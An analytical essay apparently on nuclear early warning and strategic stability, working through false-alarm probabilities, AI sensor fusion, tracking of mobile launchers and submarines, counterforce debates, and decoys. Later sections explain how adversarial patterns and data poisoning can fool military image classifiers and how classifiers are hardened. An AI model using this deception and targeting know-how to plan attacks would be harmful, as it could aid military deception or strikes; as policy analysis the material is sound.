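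Now suppose that a crisis raises the prior to 1 in 1,000. In 10 million hours there would be 10,000 attacks. The system would catch 9,900 of them and raise only about 100 false alarms, so an alarm from the same equipment would now mean about a 99 per cent chance of attack. But if Arvia or a third party could feed false data into the system and raise the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000, there would be almost 10,000 false alarms, and an alarm would mean only about a 50 per cent chance of attack.

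| Situation | Chance of attack in that hour, before the alarm | False alarm rate per hour | Chance of attack, after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | About 1% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 99% |
| Crisis with false data | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 50% |
| Calm with false data | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | About 0.01% |

The crisis in this example is severe, since a risk of 1 in 1,000 per hour adds up to more than one in four over thirteen days, the length of the Cuban missile crisis. But a prior of only 1 in 100,000 would be enough to make the alarm about as likely to be true as false.

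The calm prior is uncertain too. The record since 1949 does not rule out a true risk of attack of nearly 4 per cent a year, and at that level an alarm in an ordinary week would mean about a 30 per cent chance of attack. The false alarm rate is easier to measure. The United States held four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, about one every five months, and none of them involved a real attack. That is more than 25 times Belmar's rate, although officers at that stage were still checking the evidence.

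In a crisis, leaders may believe a false alarm. A 99 per cent chance of attack is the right answer if the prior really is 1 in 1,000, but frightened people estimate that prior from poor information. If Belmar's leaders put it at 1 in 1,000 when the truth is 1 in a million, they will treat a 9 per cent chance of attack as near certainty. The false alarm rate may also rise in a crisis, when forces are moving and crews are tired.

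Each side's precautions can affect the other side's prior. Starting bomber engines is reasonable even at a 1 per cent chance of attack, because crews can switch them off, whereas launching missiles at 1 per cent would be indefensible. But Soviet officers who saw American bombers preparing for take-off might have thought an attack on them had become more likely. The National Security Archive records that reporters asked the Pentagon whether a false alarm could set off a chain reaction in this way, and that an unnamed official would not rule it out.

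The opposite danger is that leaders doubt a true alarm. In the crisis with false data, half of the alarms are real, so a government that dismissed them all would ignore almost every attack. If Belmar's officers believe that Arvia can feed in false data, they will discount the alarm in much the same way, even if Arvia sends none on the day. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the American crews could have handled a real attack if an enemy had sent stray data first. The Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) shows Brown's related worry that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

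### When two sensors share a flaw

Suppose Belmar adds a radar that is as reliable as its satellites and fails for entirely different reasons. If both report an attack in calm times, the chance of attack rises from 1 per cent to about 99.9 per cent, because two independent false alarms in the same hour are extremely rare.

But suppose that one in ten of the satellites' false alarms comes from a fault that also sets off the radar display, such as an error in a computer that processes data from both. The chance of attack when both alarms sound is then only about 9 per cent. The second sensor still adds some evidence, but far less than it seems to, and an officer looking at two matching screens cannot tell whether the alarms have a shared cause.

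In 1980 Strategic Air Command had two displays of possible submarine-launched missiles, one fed directly by the sensors and the other by NORAD. Only the display fed by NORAD was wrong, and comparing the two exposed the error. NORAD's own screen was also correct, because its data arrived by another route, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else. Afterwards, NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages and switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare the two displays, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

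The Soviet Union apparently made a similar fix after 1983. Forden and colleagues report that it began using another satellite over the Atlantic to watch the American missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not cause false readings from both satellites at once. The two still shared other weaknesses because both relied on infrared light.

If the radar detects nothing once enough time has passed for missiles to come into its view, that is also evidence, this time against an attack. If Belmar's radar catches 99 per cent of attacks, its silence reduces the chance of attack in the crisis example from 99 per cent to about 50 per cent. The chance stays that high because the radar's silence is much weaker evidence than the satellites' alarm. The radar misses one attack in 100, whereas the satellites give a false alarm only once in 100,000 hours. In calm times, the same silence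 reduces the chance from 1 per cent to about 1 in 10,000.

### What AI could improve, and what limits it

AI could reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to decide whether it is likely to be a missile. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with known missile signatures, or flag readings that suggest a broken sensor. Such a check might have caught the random twos of 1980 within seconds.

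A tenfold cut in Belmar's false alarms would raise the chance that a calm-time alarm is real from 1 to 9 per cent. Catching more real attacks would make the radar's silence more informative. If AI reduced its misses from one attack in 100 to one in 1,000, silence in the crisis example would lower the chance of attack to about 9 per cent instead of 50. Since silent sensors helped to end the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, reducing misses may be the most useful improvement.

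Faster cross-checking would also give leaders more time to think, but software cannot make a missile come into the radar's view any sooner. A system that confirmed the satellite data in two seconds would still have to wait several minutes for the radar. If leaders used the saved time to act before the radar data arrived, they would lose the benefit of the second sensor.

The most basic limit is that such software lacks real nuclear attacks to learn from, which can also distort the scores it produces. Suppose half of the training examples are simulated attacks. A classifier trained on them will in effect assume a prior chance of attack of one in two. If it then labels a real signal "attack, 99 per cent", the actual chance of an attack in calm times is only about 1 in 100,000, because the true prior is 1 in 10 million. Engineers can correct for this only if someone tells them what prior to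 use.

A classifier may also misjudge unfamiliar events. Sunlight from an unexpected angle in 1983 and a scientific rocket in 1995 were both so rare that its training data might have included nothing similar. Agahi notes that AI may lack the political context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. Petrov's reasoning about five missiles relied on his belief about how the United States would fight, which sensors could not have provided.

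Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 alarm for a real attack, because a realistic simulation would have supplied everything the system expected to see. This seems right for software that received only the contaminated data. But the risk depends on the data source. The real satellites and radars showed nothing in 1979, so software connected directly to them could have found the same contradictions that the officers did.

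It also shows how AI could remove a safeguard by accident. If one program combines the satellite and radar data into a single picture, a flaw in that program affects both, and officers may no longer have two displays to compare. Podvig imagines the 1980 display as a polished assessment by an AI system and notes that calling NORAD might not help if NORAD did not know how the system had produced it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, would make the officers' job even harder.

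An opponent can also try to fool the software, either by sending signals that resemble an attack or by disguising a real attack as the kind of sensor fault the software has learned to dismiss. Making the software stricter about false signals can make it more likely to miss a disguised attack.

### What the United States, Russia and China are doing

The United States has said the most about its plans. In July 2021, its Northern Command ran experiments that combined a global network of sensors with AI, according to CSIS's *Advanced Situational Awareness and Implications for Integrated Deterrence*. The commander, General Glen VanHerck, said this could give leaders more time to decide, but experiments cannot show how the technology would perform in a real attack.

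In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software to combine video, satellite images, radar and classified reports into alerts with confidence scores. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the software should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to human analysts or feed automated processes. The request is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, and a rare official admission that existing tools are bad at telling closely spaced objects apart and keeping threat models up to date. It does not show that such a system works or is in service.

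Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work continues in areas such as protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack. This is hard to reconcile with Kimball's description of a race to put AI into nuclear command. The discrepancy may arise partly because a tool for ordinary missile defence can end up also supplying nuclear warning without anyone counting it as a nuclear project.

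The available statements about Russia and China are more general. Lin wrote in 2025 that it was not publicly known how any particular country used AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control. China's November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons does not rule out AI in early warning. Around 2021, CSIS predicted that China's military would keep adopting AI and cloud computing to share information and make decisions faster, and said Russia was improving its command and surveillance systems. Neither observation establishes that either country uses AI to analyse missile warnings.

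China's choices could matter a good deal because it now appears to have the basic elements of a launch-on-warning posture. Forden and colleagues noted in 2000 that Russia had gained more than fifteen years of experience since Petrov's alarm, and a database of natural phenomena that could help it design better systems. A country with newer satellites has probably recorded fewer false alarms, and so has fewer examples of strange reflections and stray rockets to train its software on.

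## Step three: test whether better sensors threaten retaliatory forces

A government that is confident its nuclear weapons would survive an attack can wait when it receives a doubtful warning. Sensors that could find those weapons would weaken that confidence. To judge whether a sensor can do this, an analyst needs to know how long an attacker could keep track of one hidden weapon, and how likely the attacker is to know where all of them are at the same moment.

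### How quickly an attacker loses a mobile launcher

A satellite in low orbit passes over a place and moves on. The gap before the next look, called the revisit time, has shrunk a great deal. Around 1990, two French SPOT satellites could photograph a given target once a day. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, report that Planet's 21 SkySat satellites average six looks a day and that the company plans to raise that to 30. A SPOT satellite cost $200 million to build, while a SkySat costs less than $5 million.

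A launcher that can drive in any direction at speed *v* will be somewhere inside a circle of radius *vt* after time *t*, so the search area is π(*vt*)². An attacker that waits twice as long has four times the area to search. The table is for a launcher driving at 60 km/h in open country. The last column shows roughly how many nuclear warheads would cover the area if each destroyed any launcher within 3 kilometres. The 3-kilometre radius is invented, and the count does not include the extra warheads needed because blasts overlap.

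| Time since last sighting | Distance driven | Search area | Warheads to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 km | 314 square km | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 30 km | 2,830 square km | 100 |
| 48 minutes (30 looks a day) | 48 km | 7,240 square km | 256 |
| 4 hours (six looks a day) | 240 km | 181,000 square km | 6,400 |

In practice, launchers mostly keep to roads. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) notes that the Soviet SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons, so it could use only certain roads and areas. On a road without junctions, a launcher last seen 30 minutes ago is somewhere on a 60-kilometre stretch, which ten warheads would cover, instead of the 100 needed if it could drive in any direction. But each junction adds more road to cover. And even an attacker that watched the launcher until it fired its own missile would face a 30-minute gap if the missile took that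 long to arrive and could not change course in flight.

Cameras also lose launchers at night and under cloud. Radar satellites work in both conditions because they send out their own radio waves and record the echoes. They have other limits, according to a research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021). One radar mode detects only moving vehicles, and another covers only a small area at a time. Orbits are also predictable, so a launcher crew can keep the attacker from seeing it move by driving only between satellite passes. In a gap of some tens of minutes, it can drive tens of kilometres and hide.

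*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, examined how many satellites would close the gaps. It tested several radar constellations by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a scenario many times with random variations. It also modelled how the searcher's uncertainty grows and how an attacker would plan strikes against a large and a smaller nuclear force. The thesis found that tracking launchers would require 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that the system would be vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or already available. The Stanton proposal mentions jammers and simple decoys.

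MacDonald's result on price is less likely to last than the result on jamming. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of reaching low orbit at about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on the Falcon Heavy, and think it could fall to $500. Cheaper launches would make a constellation of 50 or 200 satellites easier to afford, but they would not prevent jamming from the ground.

How much AI can learn from satellite images depends on their resolution. Planet's smallest satellites photograph the whole Earth every day at 4-metre resolution, so a 20-metre vehicle would be five pixels long. At the SkySats' half-metre resolution, it would be 40 pixels long, but those satellites photograph only selected places.

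Launchers are also rare. Suppose Belmar has 100 of them among a million heavy lorries, and Arvia's classifier recognises 99 per cent of launchers but mislabels one lorry in 1,000 as a launcher. It would flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 lorries. Arvia would do better to follow each launcher from its garrison than to pick it out of the traffic later, but a single long gap in coverage could force it to search the traffic again.

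In the best-known attempt to hunt mobile launchers, the United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers during the 1991 Gulf War and could not confirm that it had destroyed any. Long and Green consider this a misleading guide to nuclear war. The Americans had not mapped the Iraqi launch sites and hiding places beforehand. Iraqi crews took orders by landline and courier, which left few radio signals to intercept. A fighter-bomber with conventional bombs also needs a much more exact target location than a nuclear missile does.

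Long and Green contrast the Scud hunt with a prepared effort to find Soviet launchers, ordered by President Reagan in 1985. An SS-25 missile travelled with a command vehicle, a field kitchen, a fuel tanker and guards, all of which might use radios. American intelligence could learn where the convoys usually went by listening for years. Long and Green think this had some success, but their evidence is thin because much of the record is secret. The National Security Agency's official history has two pages on the subject, and censors have blacked out both. Their criticism of the Scud comparison is stronger, because the Gulf War shows only that an unprepared hunt can fail and is weak evidence about a hunt that begins ten years before a war.

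### What an attacker can hear under water

Seawater blocks radar and radio almost completely, so navies mostly rely on sound to find submarines. Passive sonar picks up the noise of machinery and propellers, and gives a submarine's direction but often not its distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, but the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo. Some aircraft carry detectors that sense how a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a detector ten times as sensitive works only slightly more than twice as far away. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

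Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) explains that a sonar system may have to decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine or just noise. It therefore faces the same trade-off between false alarms and misses as a missile-warning satellite. Machine learning can improve this judgement and apply it across many sensors. Breaking Defense (2024) describes algorithms that already combine acoustic clues from scores of scattered sensors. Stefanick finds that neural networks work best when combined with knowledge of ocean physics, and that they still do worse as the signal gets fainter against the background. Beyond a certain density of false alarms, tracking software can fail even with unlimited computing power.

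Stefanick also worked through a search that could apply to either Russia or China. Five missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres of sea near home, each in its own region, and the United States knows the regions' boundaries. It sends two attack submarines into each region, which move at 10 km/h, detect everything within 10 kilometres, never give a false alarm and meet no resistance. If the missile submarines stayed still, the attack submarines would find all five in 63 days. But the missile submarines can move into water that has already been searched, so the chance of finding a given one within *t* days is about 1 − e^(−*t*/63). The chance of having found all five is only about 10 per cent after 60 days. After 180 days it is roughly 77 per cent, and the chance for each submarine is roughly 95 per cent.

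These assumptions favour the hunter, but the result depends heavily on detection range. If AI doubled the range to 20 kilometres, each hunter would search twice as much water per day, and the chance of finding all five submarines in 60 days would rise from 10 to about 45 per cent. A gain that large would matter in a long war, but it would be much less useful to an attacker that wanted to find every submarine in the first week, or that was looking for American submarines, whose patrol areas cover tens of millions of square kilometres.

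A navy can avoid the search by following each submarine from port. The United States did this to the Soviet Union for years. Sound travels most slowly at a certain depth and bends back towards that layer, so it can carry for hundreds of miles. The US Navy laid a network of underwater microphones called SOSUS to use this effect. SOSUS gave a submarine's rough position, and attack submarines and aircraft used it to find the submarine. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines carrying them had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the Americans were waiting. Long and Green report that American submarines collided with the Soviet submarines they were trailing at least three times in 1970 alone.

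From the 1970s, the Soviet Union built submarines with longer-range missiles and kept them close to home, in waters that its navy could defend and that were too shallow for long-distance listening. This made the submarines harder to trail, but the US Navy may still have trailed them. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said the Navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". His recollection may overstate what the Navy could do, but it contradicts the common belief that submarines have always been safe.

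Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. Their newer submarines are quieter, and the US Navy had 50 attack submarines in 2022, compared with 96 in the two oceans in 1985. Underwater drones would not easily fill the gap. They lack the endurance to follow a submarine for long, so they would have to hand it over to one another and communicate without the submarine hearing them. Stefanick estimates that covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones, even assuming a generous range of 10 kilometres for their signals.

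The defender can use many of the same inventions, usually more easily. A navy can lay sensors and mines in its own coastal waters, repair them, and collect years of local sound recordings to train its software. An attack submarine that searches those waters for months risks discovery the whole time. If it finds and follows a missile submarine, that submarine can lead it past a hidden sensor.

In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection. Sanchez considers the improvement incremental and thinks a real threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. In 2025, City St George's, a university in London, published a more dramatic forecast, in which AI coordinates whole networks of sensors and the seas may become far more transparent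 by the 2030s.

Sanchez and Stefanick make the better case, because a network still depends on what each sensor can pick up. Satellites that could see submarines directly would change this. Radar can sometimes detect traces that moving submarines leave on the surface, but Stefanick knows of no evidence that this works reliably in the open ocean against a deep, slow submarine.

### Why finding nearly all of them may not be enough

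Suppose Belmar has 100 mobile launchers and Arvia finds each one independently with probability *p*. The chance of finding all of them is *p*^100.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Average number missed | Chance of finding all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

A sensor network with a 99 per cent chance of finding each of 100 launchers would be remarkable, but it would probably still miss at least one. Arvia also has to hit what it finds. If it has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each launcher and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one it finds, its chance of destroying all 100 is about 33 per cent. Submarines and silos would reduce that chance further.

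The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they rarely would be. One bank of cloud or one new kind of shelter could hide many launchers at once. In an extreme case, Arvia finds every launcher on 19 days out of 20 and none on the twentieth. Each launcher still has a 95 per cent chance of discovery, but the chance of finding them all is now 95 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent. Shared errors therefore make complete success much more likely, but they also make failure much worse, because when the search fails Belmar has 100 launchers left instead of about five.

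Arvia might not be able to tell which kind of day it was. In peacetime it could follow the launchers for years and check its count whenever they returned to their garrisons. That would be useful practice at tracking, but it would not show how Belmar's crews hide when they expect war, and Arvia cannot rehearse destroying everything within minutes. Even a hundred good days would be weak evidence about a countermeasure that Belmar was saving for war. A sensible president would therefore ask how any claim to have located every weapon had been checked. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Lalwani wondered whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed "100% certainty" about where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

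### The dispute over who is winning

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is undermining both hiding and hardening as ways to protect nuclear weapons. An arsenal that is safe today may not be in twenty years, so they think it makes sense for nuclear powers to keep competing. They want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. Long and Green's history supports their argument, because experts repeatedly declared Soviet weapons impossible to find while American intelligence was finding some of them.

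By contrast, Glaser (2025), in *The end of MAD?*, introduces studies of mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence. Overall, they suggest that American prospects of escaping mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which both sides have a second-strike capability, are "poor and declining". Part of Glaser's reasoning, as Strategic Simplicity reports in *Variable MADness*, is that modest spending on retaliatory forces would offset very large spending on ways to attack them. Winter-Levy likewise told 80,000 Hours that states would respond as a rival learned to track their submarines.

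Both camps accept that sensors are improving, but they disagree about whether the state hiding its forces can respond in time and at an affordable cost. For China or Russia facing the United States today, the evidence favours Glaser, because MacDonald's satellites cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the countermeasures are cheap. Lieber and Press have a stronger case when the target is a small arsenal with few launchers and no submarines at sea. If a state has ten launchers instead of 100, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of finding each one has about a 90 per cent chance of finding them all.

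Govind Pimpale argues in an AI Frontiers article on disarming strikes that a large lead in AI might reverse the cost advantage. The defence is at a disadvantage if it needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile, but it would gain the advantage if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million. Pimpale expects AI-assisted research to make such savings possible by the mid-2030s, and he applies the same reasoning to radar satellites and underwater drones.

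Pimpale's spending figures for two rocket companies show that research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of their costs. Even if AI made all of that free, total costs would fall only roughly two- or threefold. A tenfold fall would require AI to make parts, materials and assembly much cheaper too. Pimpale argues that this is possible because a satellite component priced at $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware, with the rest paying for design and testing. That may well be true of some components, but it is uncertain whether it is true of a whole weapon, and this matters more to the argument than how capable the AI becomes.

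Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* also describes an attack that would largely avoid the search-area problem. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons in peacetime. An attacker that struck without warning, using missiles from submarines near the coast, might hit the launchers in under ten minutes and would have to search only for the defender's few submarines at sea. Belmar could spoil this plan by keeping some launchers on the road at all times, but it would have to suspect the danger first.

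The plan also relies on missile defence to stop any surviving missiles. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale estimates that each has a 55 per cent chance of success. If five missiles with one warhead each survived, firing eight interceptors at each would stop all five about 99 per cent of the time, assuming failures were independent. But a decoy that fooled one interceptor would probably fool the other seven, and a single submarine with 200 warheads would overwhelm the system.

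Pimpale therefore envisages about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that several thousand to tens of thousands would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Their owner would have to keep replacing them as they fell out of orbit, and Russia and China could easily build effective countermeasures. AI might make interceptors cheaper, but they would still be a poor purchase if countermeasures could defeat them.

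### Limiting damage without disarming the opponent

An attacker may not need to find every weapon. If leaders believe that nuclear war is about to start, destroying most of the enemy's weapons could save many of their own people. Strategists call this damage limitation, and American planners took it seriously. Long and Green report that the standard for the 1985 programme against Soviet mobile missiles was the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of them, a standard that is useless for a disarming strike.

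Better sensors can make a first strike look prudent at a lower perceived risk of attack, long before they can find every launcher. As a crude example, suppose that Belmar has 100 missiles and Arvia could destroy 95 of them. If Arvia strikes first, the five survivors hit it for certain. If it waits and Belmar attacks, all 100 hit it. Counting only missiles, striking first looks better once Arvia puts the probability of that attack above 5 per cent. If Arvia could destroy only half of the missiles, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

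The calculation leaves out a great deal. The first five missiles might destroy five large cities, so 100 missiles would not be 20 times as bad as five. Striking also gives up the chance that the crisis will pass, and it kills enormous numbers of people in Belmar. Leaders who weighed these things would attack only if the risk were far above 5 per cent. But the claim that one survivor is enough to deter assumes that leaders have peace as an alternative, and it is much less reassuring if they think they have already lost that choice.

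### What fear can do by itself

Belmar does not know how good Arvia's sensors are, and assuming they are bad would be reckless. Belmar has several ways to protect itself, but most of them make a mistaken launch more likely.

Belmar can disperse its launchers from their garrisons and hide them. This works well against the surprise attack that Pimpale describes, and Belmar can recall the launchers later. But in Arvia's satellite images, the dispersal looks much like preparation to fire. The launchers are also more exposed to accidents and attacks by small armed groups while they are on the road.

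Arvia can locate dispersed crews that report often by radio, but crews that stay silent may not receive an order to fire, or an order not to. Belmar could solve part of this problem by authorising local commanders in advance to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Long and Green call this dangerous and only partly effective, and note that even threatened states have been reluctant to do it. Having many launchers helps Belmar's force survive an attack, but under delegation it also raises the risk of a mistaken launch. If each of 100 crews has a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, the chance that at least one does so is about 1 per cent.

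Launch on warning keeps the decision in the capital, but it makes the country's safety depend on never believing a false alarm. Building more missiles takes longer but creates less risk in a crisis. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding each launcher, increasing the number of launchers from 100 to 200 cuts its chance of finding them all from 37 per cent to 13 per cent. Arvia may respond by building more weapons too, and it may not believe that Belmar's are only for retaliation. AI Frontiers warns that states could start making such changes before anyone has built the systems they fear.

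Fear of losing its retaliatory forces may also affect how a state uses AI. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that governments confident in their second strike are less likely to integrate AI into nuclear forces in dangerous ways. A government that expects to lose those forces within minutes has more reason to automate.

The Soviet Perimeter system fits this pattern. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders, although experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it. The United States, which has perhaps the safest submarines in the world, promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two countries are too few to test the pattern well, and they differ in many other ways. But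 if Horowitz is right, a country that gets better at finding its rival's weapons may also push the rival to hand more nuclear decisions to software.

### A breakthrough that only one side knows about

Large surveillance systems are hard to hide. Belmar could count 50 new radar satellites and would probably notice thousands of underwater drones, and it would then have years to respond. Belmar would get no such warning of a better algorithm for existing sensors. AI for passive sonar, the one improvement that Sanchez expects to work, is such an algorithm. The gain would probably be modest, but Belmar could not measure it from outside.

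The Soviet Union was in a similar position for part of the Cold War. It seems to have learned how vulnerable its submarines were partly from a spy ring inside the US Navy. Winter-Levy accepts that such an advantage could recur, though an attacker would still need to find every other kind of weapon at the same time. Pimpale thinks that a country with a large enough lead in AI might need two to five years to build a disarming capability, and that keeping it secret would give the defender less chance to prepare.

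Secrecy removes some dangers and adds others. If Belmar suspects nothing, it has no reason to disperse its launchers or adopt launch on warning, but it also has no reason to build better shelters. Arvia knows that a single spy could end its advantage, and some of its leaders may argue for using the advantage while it lasts. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it could follow many Soviet submarines, but it never knew for certain that it could have destroyed them all. An AI system that gave Arvia's leaders that certainty, rightly or wrongly, would remove one of their reasons to hold back.

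## Step four: estimate what decoys and false data do

Belmar does not have to match Arvia's sensors if it can make their results unreliable. An analyst judging a deception needs to estimate how many more weapons would survive an attack because of it, and what else it would stop the other side from seeing.

### Four ways to mislead a sensor

Concealment reduces the evidence a sensor can collect. AI could help Belmar decide when to move its launchers by turning road maps, weather forecasts and satellite orbits into a schedule for 100 of them. Belmar could also photograph its camouflaged vehicles from the air, run the pictures through a classifier and fix whatever gives them away. Arvia can respond by looking more often and with different sensors, or by searching for a launcher's support vehicles.

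Decoys add false evidence. A physical decoy might be an inflatable launcher with a heater to imitate engine heat and metal reflectors to strengthen its radar echo. An electronic decoy might be a transmitter that imitates a command post's radio traffic. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) describe how AI could improve both. One technique they discuss is the generative adversarial network, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to spot them, and each improves by competing with the other. The technique is best known for producing photographs of imaginary people, but Geist and Blumenthal think it could also produce realistic sensor signatures of military targets.

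To spot fakes, Arvia can compare data from different sensors and watch for odd behaviour, such as a launcher that never refuels. Software that detects fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, and Belmar can make these scarce. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that Belmar could add artificial features to its real radio traffic, so that Arvia never collects a clean sample.

An adversarial input exploits how a classifier works and may not fool a person. The classifier turns a picture into numbers and divides the possible values into regions such as "launcher" and "lorry". Someone with a copy of the software can calculate which small changes would move a picture from one region to another, then paint that pattern on a tarpaulin. Without a copy, Belmar could train a substitute and hope that the pattern also fools the original. Arvia can defend against this by including such patterns in its training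 data, using several classifiers built in different ways, or having a person check the picture.

Data poisoning corrupts the pictures a classifier will learn from before the classifier is built. Belmar might parade its launchers for years under distinctive ribbed canopies, then remove the canopies when war approaches. A classifier that had learned to look for canopies would then miss the launchers. An intruder could also change the labels in Arvia's image library, and AI could help pick the few changes that would do the most harm. Arvia might not detect the problem in its tests, because the test pictures would come from the same corrupted collection. It would need test pictures from a separate source and a record of where each training picture came from.

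### Fooling a classifier and hardening it

The best-known experiments on adversarial inputs are civilian. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The target classifier labelled it as a different sign in every laboratory picture and in about 85 per cent of video frames from a moving car. A physical pattern can therefore keep working as distance and angle change. But the researchers knew which classifier they were attacking, and a car's camera captures a sign in much more detail than a satellite captures a launcher. A pattern for a vehicle that is 40 pixels long in a satellite image would have to be coarse.

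Hardening a classifier against altered pictures helps, but it can make the classifier less accurate on normal ones. Also in 2018, Madry and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. An ordinary network labelled 95 per cent of normal pictures correctly, but under 4 per cent after an attacker had changed each pixel slightly. A network trained on altered pictures correctly labelled 87 per cent of normal pictures and 46 per cent of altered ones. By 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues had raised accuracy on altered pictures to about 74 per cent.

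These tests are hard on the classifier because the attacker can adjust every pixel. Belmar can change only the vehicle and its surroundings, and to fool a sonar it would have to change a sound as it travels through the sea. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to a military classifier's error rate. But they do show that a high score on ordinary pictures is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform against someone trying to fool it.

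### How many of the targets are real

Suppose Belmar has 100 launchers and 400 decoys. Arvia's classifier flags 95 per cent of the launchers and 20 per cent of the decoys. That is 95 launchers and 80 decoys, so 54 per cent of the 175 flagged objects are launchers. Belmar then builds better decoys, and the classifier flags 80 per cent of them. It now flags 415 objects, of which 23 per cent are launchers, and still misses five launchers.

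Whether the better decoys save any launchers depends on how many weapons Arvia has. If it has 415 or more, it can attack everything on the list, and the same five launchers survive. If it has only 175 and has to choose at random, it destroys about 40 launchers and leaves 60.

Arvia could make its classifier stricter, so that it flags, say, only 60 per cent of launchers and 30 per cent of the better decoys. Or it could add a second, independent sensor that flags 95 per cent of launchers and only 20 per cent of the better decoys, and attack only the objects that both the classifier and the sensor flag. The table assumes that every weapon destroys its target.

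| Arvia's problem | Launchers flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of targets that are real | Launchers left if Arvia has 175 weapons | Launchers left if it has plenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original decoys | 95 | 80 | 54% | 5 | 5 |
| Better decoys | 95 | 320 | 23% | 60 | 5 |
| Better decoys, stricter classifier | 60 | 120 | 33% | 42 | 40 |
| Better decoys, second sensor | 90 | 64 | 58% | 10 | 10 |

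The second sensor removes most of the decoys' effect but doubles the number of launchers Arvia misses. Belmar's obvious response is to build decoys that fool both sensors. If each sensor flagged 80 per cent of them, Arvia would be back to 346 targets, of which about 26 per cent would be real.

If Belmar had no decoys but hid its launchers well enough that Arvia found only 80 per cent of them, 20 would survive however many weapons Arvia had. Decoys, by contrast, are most useful against an attacker short of weapons or time, so a state facing a much larger arsenal should be careful about relying on them.

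### Geist's case against the all-seeing battlefield

In October 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff predicted that, early in the new century, it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues that computers cannot make this possible. He also thinks AI could greatly affect deterrence even if retaliatory forces stay safe. Insight Turkey's review of the book, drawing on Geist's history, traces the same hope back to SAGE, an American air-defence computer system of the 1950s.

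Geist's first reason is that the data may be wrong. An enemy may have planted a report, or a sensor may be faulty, so Arvia needs a theory of which data to ignore. It cannot get that theory from the data alone, because the data that seem to support it might be unreliable too (Lin 2025, *More Data Is Not the Answer*).

If Belmar's 400 decoys were perfect, with the same shape, heat and radio traffic as its launchers, Arvia would see 500 identical objects. Each would have a 20 per cent chance of being real, and a faster computer could not improve on that. The better decoys in the example are almost as good, at 23 per cent. Geist said in a KBIA radio interview, *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear disasters*, that nobody can make up for missing knowledge by buying a bigger computer.

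Arvia can still identify some real launchers, because some evidence is very hard to fake. A vehicle that fires a test missile is a launcher, and a spy may have seen one up close. Arvia could then follow those vehicles, although it would lose this advantage whenever it lost track of them.

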